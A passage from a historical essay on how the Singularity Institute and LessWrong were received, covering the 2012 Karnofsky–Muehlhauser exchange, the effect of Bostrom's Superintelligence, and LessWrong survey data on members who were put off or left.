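Muehlhauser's frankness impressed some readers, including one who was amazed that he could say such things in public and wrote, "I just fell in love with SI." But a second reader asked why anyone should trust an organisation that had claimed extraordinary rationality while behaving so irrationally. A third wondered whether staff who had ignored the standard books on running a charity might also have ignored the basics when they disagreed with mainstream AI researchers.

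Someone who had watched two Wikimedia charities go through a similar muddle thought the institute was quite normal. That is probably true, and it would be a reasonable excuse for most charities, but it was a weaker excuse for the institute because its supporters said it had unusual insight into how to think.

Muehlhauser (2012), in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, answered the criticism point by point that July. He agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague, and that its staff, including him, had often overestimated their rationality. He also agreed that it had few impressive endorsements, and said as far as he knew it had not tried very hard to get them. The staff had focused on attracting supporters because, until recently, there had been too little money or interest to start a proper research team.

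Muehlhauser also defended the institute, noting that the leading AI textbook discussed Friendly AI and the risk from AI for three and a half pages. He quoted Yudkowsky's reply that nearly every critic had a different solution they considered obvious. Kurzweil wanted to merge people with machines, and other researchers had proposed various goals that would supposedly make an AI safe. Hardly any of them had suggested building AI as a tool, as Karnofsky did. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the institute had not dealt with Karnofsky's objection, but it does not excuse the vagueness Muehlhauser had already admitted.

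The two men disagreed about how to tell whether someone is rational. Muehlhauser cited research showing that rationality only weakly predicts success in life, and said that inheriting a billion dollars was a more reliable way to succeed. Karnofsky replied that he believed rationality was a strong predictor among people with a good education and no trouble meeting their basic needs.

One LessWrong reader suggested they were talking about different things. Psychologists' tests mostly check for textbook errors, such as letting the number on a spinning wheel affect an estimate of how many African countries belong to the United Nations. A person can avoid all these errors and still choose the wrong project or never ask for advice.

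Muehlhauser disagreed that donors should withhold their money. He argued that reforming the institute would be easier than starting a new one, since it already had donors, supporters and experience with a cause that reminds people of science fiction and apocalyptic religion. He conceded that it also had "some bad reputation" that a new organisation would lack. He said that improvements cost money, so withholding donations would slow them down. But in May he had listed many recent improvements that cost very little, which weakened this argument.

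Karnofsky was not persuaded. He thought donors should compare the institute with every charity that asked for money, not only with the few that worked on AI.

### What the experts' silence meant

In 2012 Karnofsky assumed that the more important a subject was, the more likely some group of people understood it deeply and had the credentials to show it. On AI, the institute's staff did not seem to him to be those people. If the real experts said nothing about the institute's warnings, he thought, they probably had strong counterarguments they had not bothered to write down. His best guess was that these counterarguments were similar to his own point about tools. His friends with technical jobs often found that point intuitive, and none of the institute's supporters he had spoken to could explain well why it was wrong.

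You can infer very little from experts' silence about an argument unless you know they have looked at it. Suppose a researcher who has refuted the argument has an 80% chance of saying nothing, and one who has never thought about it has a 95% chance. If you start out thinking the two cases equally likely, hearing nothing should only lower your estimate that the researcher has a refutation from 50% to about 46%. Karnofsky assumed that experts would have looked at the argument if there had been anything to worry about.

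He began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013, where he met more people who worked on AI. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's questions or reluctant to discuss them for fear of seeming unserious. These colleagues did not necessarily have a definite reason to dismiss the risk. His team began a brief investigation in January 2014. In June he wrote that he was trying to find out whether so little was happening because of "justified confidence that action is not needed now", and guessed that this was not the reason.

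Karnofsky's evidence is second-hand, and he gave no numbers. The fear of seeming unserious fits multifoliaterose's prediction that people would avoid the subject. But Karnofsky did not say that the institute had caused the fear, and decades of films about murderous robots could have caused it on their own.

Tallinn had also reported, years earlier, that he could not find a good rebuttal in the Bay Area. Karnofsky talked to him at length in 2011 and came away unconvinced. Perhaps Karnofsky took the same finding more seriously when it came from friends inside the field, who were not asking him to support anything.

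### *Superintelligence* and Puerto Rico

Karnofsky skimmed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* before it came out in 2014 and thought its message was very similar to the institute's, though "more clearly and carefully stated". He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it.

Instead, the book attracted much favourable attention, including from public figures. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher and co-author of the textbook Muehlhauser had mentioned, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem" (the problem of giving an AI goals that match human values). Karnofsky did not find the criticisms he read compelling. He saw no AI researcher make his own argument about tools, so it could hardly have been their unspoken reason for ignoring the institute. His friends in the field gave him the impression that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

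Researchers who had never come across these points could not have been withholding a refutation of them, nor could they have rejected the institute's version because of its length, its jargon or its author's lack of a degree. Those things may still help explain why the argument had not reached them, since somebody has to read a text before recommending it to a colleague.

His team had paused its investigation to wait for a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico on AI safety, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. Karnofsky thought the open letter that followed was too broad to count as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. But after hearing reports from the conference, he concluded that he had been wrong to think there were strong hidden counterarguments.

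People who attend a conference on AI safety are more likely than their colleagues to take the subject seriously, so the meeting could not show what the whole field thought. It was better evidence on Karnofsky's narrower question of whether AI researchers knew of a decisive objection, because if they did, somebody there would probably have heard it.

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) concluded that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks from AI. They involve technical and social questions that do not naturally belong to any branch of computer science. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought about them more than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. In 2012 he had counted the lack of expert endorsement against MIRI, but by 2016 he thought its staff were about as close to being experts as anyone.

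Endorsements can still be good evidence. If specialists have studied a claim and nearly all of them reject it, an outsider should usually believe them. But when almost nobody has studied a question, an outsider has to find out what the specialists have read before deciding how much weight to give their opinions.

### Why the book might have worked where the institute had not

*Superintelligence* may have succeeded partly because it made a good argument that the institute had presented badly. But the book also came from an Oxford philosopher, and it appeared when machine learning, in which programs learn from data, was advancing quickly. A researcher reading it in 2014 had more reason than a reader in 2008 to think that very capable AI was possible. Any of these differences could have helped, and we can't tell from Karnofsky's account which ones did.

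The institute's own leaders thought a university affiliation mattered. In his July 2012 reply, Muehlhauser wrote that Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute could bring credibility because it was part of Oxford, while his own organisation was freer to do unusual things. Bostrom likewise said that being inside a university made it much easier to get academics' attention.

But an Oxford connection alone was not enough to win experts over. Oxford University Press published Yudkowsky's chapter on the risk from AI in 2008, in a book that Bostrom co-edited, and four years later Karnofsky still found almost no experts who endorsed the argument. The chapter was also far shorter than the Sequences, which is slight evidence against the idea that people only needed a shorter text.

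Muehlhauser also predicted that Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence*, would cover only a small part of what researchers at the two institutes had worked out in conversation. If he was right, the book brought some of the institute's ideas to readers the institute had not managed to reach.

Karnofsky is an odd example of the power of presentation, because he had understood the argument for years. The book seemed familiar when he skimmed it, but other people's reactions to it changed his mind.

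He also had reasons unrelated to the book. He learned more about deep learning, which uses large artificial neural networks, and about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Progress in these methods weakened his main technical objection. The methods made it seem more likely that an AI that acts by itself would be easier to build than a tool that only gives advice. They also made it very hard to see how a program reaches its conclusions, and he had been counting on people being able to check a tool's reasoning.

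He also came to think better of the people involved. Shulman's reasoning particularly impressed him, and he found that MIRI's key staff generally based their arguments on probabilities of at least 1% or 10%. MIRI also became better run and more focused, which addressed some of his 2012 complaints.

Reading history made Karnofsky less suspicious of people who relied mainly on reasoning. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, for example, argued from simple principles for the abolition of slavery and equal rights for women long before most people agreed. Karnofsky knew that such examples can mislead, because people remember the thinkers who turned out to be right, but he thought there were too many for selective memory to be the whole explanation.

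By 2016 Karnofsky was sharing a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute. Karnofsky thought his changing social circle had played only a minor part in shifting his views. He may be right, but people are poor judges of how much their friends influence them.

He also asked himself whether he should have changed his mind sooner, and whether he had been stubborn or had wanted to avoid associating with low-status people and arguments. It did not feel that way to him. He remembered his views shifting gradually as he learned new things, and he did not think people who still held his old opinions were necessarily unreasonable. He had changed his mind about the danger from AI and about what the experts knew, but he did not take back his judgement of how the institute had been run before 2012, which Muehlhauser had largely shared.

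Through Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky became a major funder of AI safety work, starting with a contribution to the Future of Life Institute's research grants in 2015. He now works at Anthropic, where he led the development of the safety policy described in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

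## How many people were put off, and whether it mattered

Karnofsky recorded why he kept his distance and what changed his mind, but hardly anyone else did. Most people who disliked what they found just stopped reading, and nobody counted them. The community's own history gives a peak of over 15,000 pageviews a day, but that could mean 500 enthusiasts opening thirty pages each or 15,000 strangers who each looked at one page and never came back.

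### Leaving without saying why

Written complaints are a poor measure of how many people were put off. LessWrong's *Criticisms of The Rationalist Movement*, an index of such posts, lists 37, only four of them from before 2014. The index is incomplete, since it omits multifoliaterose's 2010 post about the institute's public relations. Even a complete index would cover only people who cared enough about the community to write an essay about its faults.

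Effective altruists had a similar difficulty when they surveyed their movement after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of their biggest donors. *FTX Community Response Survey Results* includes a warning that the people the crisis hurt most might have been more likely to answer, or might have left and never answered. The first would make the results too negative and the second too positive, and the answers alone can't show which happened.

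The reasons people give for leaving aren't always the real ones either. In the comments on *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a member who loved game theory and the theory of computation had spent a week thinking seriously about leaving LessWrong. The member cited reasons similar to other critics', along with "some unverbalized frustration", but it turned out the member wasn't really interested in the singularity, existential risk, cognitive biases, cryonics, Friendly AI, quantum physics or even decision theory.

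A count of the people put off by the community's manners might have included this member, who would probably have been just as bored by a politer site. Other members suggested posting about mathematics instead of leaving, and one said they were in the same position. The member said it felt like "summoning Gauss" when John Baez appeared and recommended his own blog.

Yudkowsky thought that people who objected to his lack of a PhD had already rejected his ideas on other grounds. Conversely, a person who finds a writer insufferable may tell friends that the argument was weak, because that sounds more respectable.

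### What the early surveys counted

LessWrong members have surveyed the site's readers since its first year. *This LessWrong Survey had the lowest turnout since Scott's original survey* gives the number of respondents each time:

| Results published | Respondents |
|---|---|
| May 2009 | 166 |
| December 2011 | 1,090 |
| December 2012 | 1,195 |
| January 2014, for the 2013 survey | 1,636 |
| January 2015 | 1,503 |
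| May 2016 | 3,083 |

The number of respondents grew almost tenfold in under five years, so whatever put people off did not stop the community from growing. It might have grown faster if fewer people had been put off, but these figures can't show that.

They are also a poor measure of the community's size. Alexander's *2011 Survey Results* covers 1,090 respondents. He forgot to ask who had an account, but 165 reported no karma and another 406 skipped the question, which left 519 who had definitely posted something.

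The next survey was open for 23 days, and about half of the respondents were "lurkers", people who read the site without posting. *2012 Survey Results* (2012) gives no estimate of how many members there were, only "I don't know", and mentions people whose lives more or less revolved around the community but who had never taken the survey. Another member had found 1,390 accounts with at least ten comments, while only about 600 respondents had ever commented, so about 800 of the site's more active commenters had either left or not taken the survey.

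According to estimates in the same write-up, 500 of the 2012 respondents had also taken the 2011 survey, 400 had been around in 2011 without taking it, and 300 were new. We can use these figures to estimate very roughly how many people left between the surveys. Of the 900 respondents who were around in both years, 56% had taken the first survey. If the same share of the first survey's respondents who were still around took the second, then about 900 of them were still around and the other 190 had left.

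That is about one respondent in six. The true figure could be higher, because people who answer one survey are probably more likely than average to answer the next. It could also be lower, because the 2011 survey stayed open ten days longer. The figure also doesn't separate people who left in disgust from those who left for other reasons, such as a student who got a job and ran out of time.

People who had been around longer were more likely to believe in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics and less likely to believe in God. They may have changed their minds after reading the site. But the same pattern would appear if nobody changed their mind and people who doubted many-worlds or believed in God tended to leave.

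Respondents to the 2012 survey were also asked to describe LessWrong in at most 140 characters. One called it "One of the few sane places on Earth", and another "Robot god apocalypse cult spinoff from Harry Potter". A third wrote only "EY cult", using Yudkowsky's initials. Some were surely joking, but all of them were interested enough to fill in a long questionnaire, so noticing that LessWrong looked like a cult did not always make a person leave.

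### The complaints of 2016

By 2016, many members had moved to other blogs and social media. That year's survey was also open to this "diaspora", which helps explain why the number of respondents doubled. According to *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis Part Two*, 84.6% of those who answered the question about commenting had not commented on LessWrong in the past year.

Respondents could write down, in separate boxes, what had been wrong with the site's philosophy and its community at its peak. The survey's author sorted the replies by hand. On the philosophy, 20 replies mentioned narrow scholarship, 16 arrogance, 14 lack of rigour, 10 reinventing existing ideas and 10 being a personality cult. Thirteen said nothing was wrong. On the community, 12 found it unwelcoming, 11 complained of groupthink, 10 thought it too contrarian and nine thought it cultish.

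These are largely the complaints outsiders had made since 2010, so the critics were not inventing them. But the counts are a poor guide to how common each complaint was, because many people skip open questions, and someone who disliked the arrogance might have written about something else. The author also forgot to ask what was good about the community, and admitted this made the picture "pretty one sided". One reader noticed that a complaint about people's obsession with Roko's basilisk had been counted as its opposite.

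People can complain about a site without leaving it. The reader who looked most closely at the data found that people who had both read and commented on LessWrong made more complaints, on average, than everyone else. These commenters were more likely to complain about jargon and less likely to complain about the focus on AI. The reader found no typical complainer, "just a bunch of people with different opinions", but had not run any statistical tests. The data would not have included people who left as soon as they encountered the jargon.

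The survey also asked a question that bore more directly on why people left: "Would you consider rejoining LessWrong?" Of the 1,646 people who answered, 668 said they had never left. Among the other 978, 557 said yes, 205 said yes under certain conditions, and 216 said no. So 78% of those who had left would at least consider coming back. The author summed up their conditions as "Content, content, content." They wanted something worth reading, which suggests that many had left because the good writers had gone elsewhere.

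Even this question was ambiguous. Only 354 people listed themselves as active on LessWrong, just over half of the 668 who had supposedly never left. The author thought some respondents had read the question as being about leaving the community. Counting everyone active on the site or at its meetups brings the total to 493, which still leaves about a quarter of the 668 unexplained.

In the survey, 71% of 1,469 respondents wanted a successor to LessWrong to pay more attention to outside sources, and fewer than 1% wanted it to pay less. More than half wanted more experts. Many of the people who stayed therefore agreed with the academics who found the community too pleased with its own ideas. But only 32% wanted the successor to be more academic or formal, and 56% wanted no change.

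In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked people who worked on the long-term future, or were interested in doing so, to rate 34 organisations, texts and meeting places on a scale from "Hindered my positive impact a lot" to "Helped me a lot to have positive impact". It encouraged them to criticise even on a gut feeling. This is a good way to find out whether a group did harm, but Open Philanthropy had picked the respondents because it expected them to do a lot of good, so anyone whom a bad first meeting had put off the whole subject would not have been on the list. The public report gives only the ten highest scores on each measure, because the staff worried that readers would think too badly of organisations with low scores.

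All these surveys recruited their respondents through the community or neighbouring communities. Learning about people who never joined would have required recruiting elsewhere, for example by asking several hundred mathematics students whether they had heard of the institute and what they thought of it. The closest thing is multifoliaterose's account of his fellow graduate students, which has no numbers.

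### Were they worth reaching?

The members who argued about the damage in 2010 had even less evidence. A fairly new member wrote in the first comment on multifoliaterose's post that the community's odd behaviour must "alienate huge numbers of potential quality audience", but they were guessing from their own experience.

Vassar reportedly thought the people put off were too irrational to be worth reaching. The only source for this is multifoliaterose's summary of a private correspondence. multifoliaterose said he might have misunderstood, and invited Vassar to correct him in public.

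multifoliaterose himself thought the losses large enough to make donations harmful, while Shulman thought the institute had done the cause more good than harm. By October 2010, multifoliaterose had moved some way towards Shulman. In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, he explained that his very low opinion of Yudkowsky's project applied only to the attempt to build a Friendly AI with a dozen or so people. He had not meant Yudkowsky's networking and advocacy, which he said might be good and very important.

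Another member had pointed out that anyone who mainly wanted an academically respectable case for existential risk could give money to Bostrom's institute at Oxford. This was good advice, given how well academics later received *Superintelligence*. Having this alternative also weakens the claim that the Singularity Institute was ruining the cause for everybody, since people who disliked it could still listen to Bostrom's institute.

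One reader defended the view attributed to Vassar, arguing that the people who build or fund AI need to understand the danger properly, and that this meant reading the Sequences. Another found this baffling, because rich people are often not very rational. This reader argued that if they spent another hundred million dollars on existential risk, the world would be safer even if much of it went to the less likely dangers.

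A community can gain from putting people off only if the people it loses are less able to do the work than those who stay. Suppose 1,000 people come across the institute's argument, and 20 of them are trained mathematicians who could do useful research. Something about the community then drives away 600 of the 1,000.

| Who leaves (invented figures) | Mathematicians who stay | Others who stay |
|---|---|---|
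| 600 people at random | 8 | 392 |
| 600 people, including 18 of the mathematicians | 2 | 398 |
| 600 people, including 2 of the mathematicians | 18 | 382 |

The last community has nine times as many mathematicians as the second, although all three have 400 members, who may be equally happy with one another. Even losing people at random harms the institute, because it loses 12 of its 20 mathematicians and those who remain are no better than before. Vassar's reported view makes sense only if the real community resembled the one in the last row.

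People who can't stand long, difficult texts may not enjoy research, so the length of the Sequences might still have kept a fair share of those suited to it. Boasting was more likely to drive away suitable people, because the mathematicians and physicists whose training the institute needed have a strong taboo against it. Their reaction came from professional manners, not irrationality.

The community had not driven all mathematicians away. In the *2012 Survey Results*, 109 people (9.2%) gave mathematics as their profession, 66 gave physics and 39 gave AI, which are impressive numbers for a website that anyone could join. But 41% of the respondents were students, so some of the mathematicians may have been undergraduates. Nobody knows how many mathematicians looked at the site and left, either. The site was very good at keeping mathematicians if they made up 2% of visitors, but was losing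 most of them if they made up 30%.

The survey also offers a small test of whether the people who stayed were unusually rational. Respondents guessed the year Thomas Bayes was born and said how likely they were to be right to within 20 years. (Bayes, whose theorem is the community's favourite, was born in 1701.) Of the 118 people who were about 50% sure, only 17% were right. The result was much the same among the 210 or so respondents who had been in the community for at least two years and had at least 100 karma.

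The write-up calls this "atrocious", but says the question may have been unfair, since Bayesian statistics seems more modern than it is and the previous year's results had been encouraging. A single question about a date can't settle much. Respondents did report very high IQs, averaging 139, though only 382 of them gave a figure. The site may well have attracted clever people, but the answers to the date question are slight evidence against the idea that its manners left it with people of unusually good judgement.

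Who left may have mattered more than how many. When the survey asked how much people gave each year to the institute and the Center for Applied Rationality, 961 answered. They gave an average of $309, or about $297,000 in total, but at least three quarters of them gave nothing. With donations this uneven, the institute could have lost hundreds of ordinary readers with no noticeable drop in income, but losing one wealthy donor would have seriously reduced it.

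People who kept reading did not necessarily become supporters either. When asked in 2012 which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100, only 13.5% of respondents chose unfriendly AI, while 23% chose an engineered pandemic, the most common answer.

### What attracted people

Some of the things that put people off also brought others in. Some readers found the hero of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story as irritating as Yudkowsky himself, but the story had led 22% of the 2012 survey respondents to LessWrong. In 2016 it had led 26%, or 542 people, more than any other route. Nobody asked how many readers had avoided Yudkowsky's other work because of the story.

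The member who translated much of the Sequences into Slovak described what they had meant to him in a comment on *Why I Am Not a Rationalist*. He had once belonged to a circle of clever religious people and could discuss many things with them, but not atheism. He had other friends for psychology and for programming. People who wanted to improve themselves did not care about evidence, and the sceptics he knew thought self-improvement was naive. When he read the Sequences, he thought, "Oh, great! I am not insane," and then realised that everyone who agreed with him was on the other side of the planet.

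The translator came to see Yudkowsky's blog as a way of attracting compatible people without having to talk to hundreds of strangers to find a few. He tried the same thing, and after two years and more than a thousand translated pages, he had found fewer than a dozen people, plus another dozen an hour away in Vienna. This was enough to make him happy, but it shows how few people the method might reach.

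Another reader, whose friends had mostly ignored the site or found it briefly amusing, suspected that a test at age thirteen could predict who would like LessWrong twenty years later. If that is true, a gentler or harsher tone would have changed few people's minds about the site. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people such as Karnofsky liked the style and still stayed away for years.

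A member who disagreed with multifoliaterose about publicity warned that a statement worded to suit one audience can lose another that matters more. Some people had taken an interest in the institute because Yudkowsky said things that most listeners found unbelievable, and they might never have noticed him otherwise. Since he was asking for donations, somebody was also bound to ask whether he thought his work was more valuable than everyone else's. multifoliaterose answered that organisations often reveal some things only when asked. He was fairly certain that the institute was losing the more important audience, but he could not show it.

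The two audiences can hear the same words differently. A programmer in the discussion said non-technical colleagues complained about hearing "maybe" and "probably" too often. The programmer considered "it'll probably work" an accurate description of software, but the colleagues seemed to take it as a lack of backbone.

Vladimir Nesov, another member, objected that people can't choose how certain they are, and that pretending to be less certain amounts to lying. multifoliaterose replied that a writer can sound less overconfident without pretending, by giving the reasons before the conclusion. This is sensible advice for a short article, but Yudkowsky had already tried it at full length in the Sequences, and only a quarter of the 2012 respondents had read nearly all of them.
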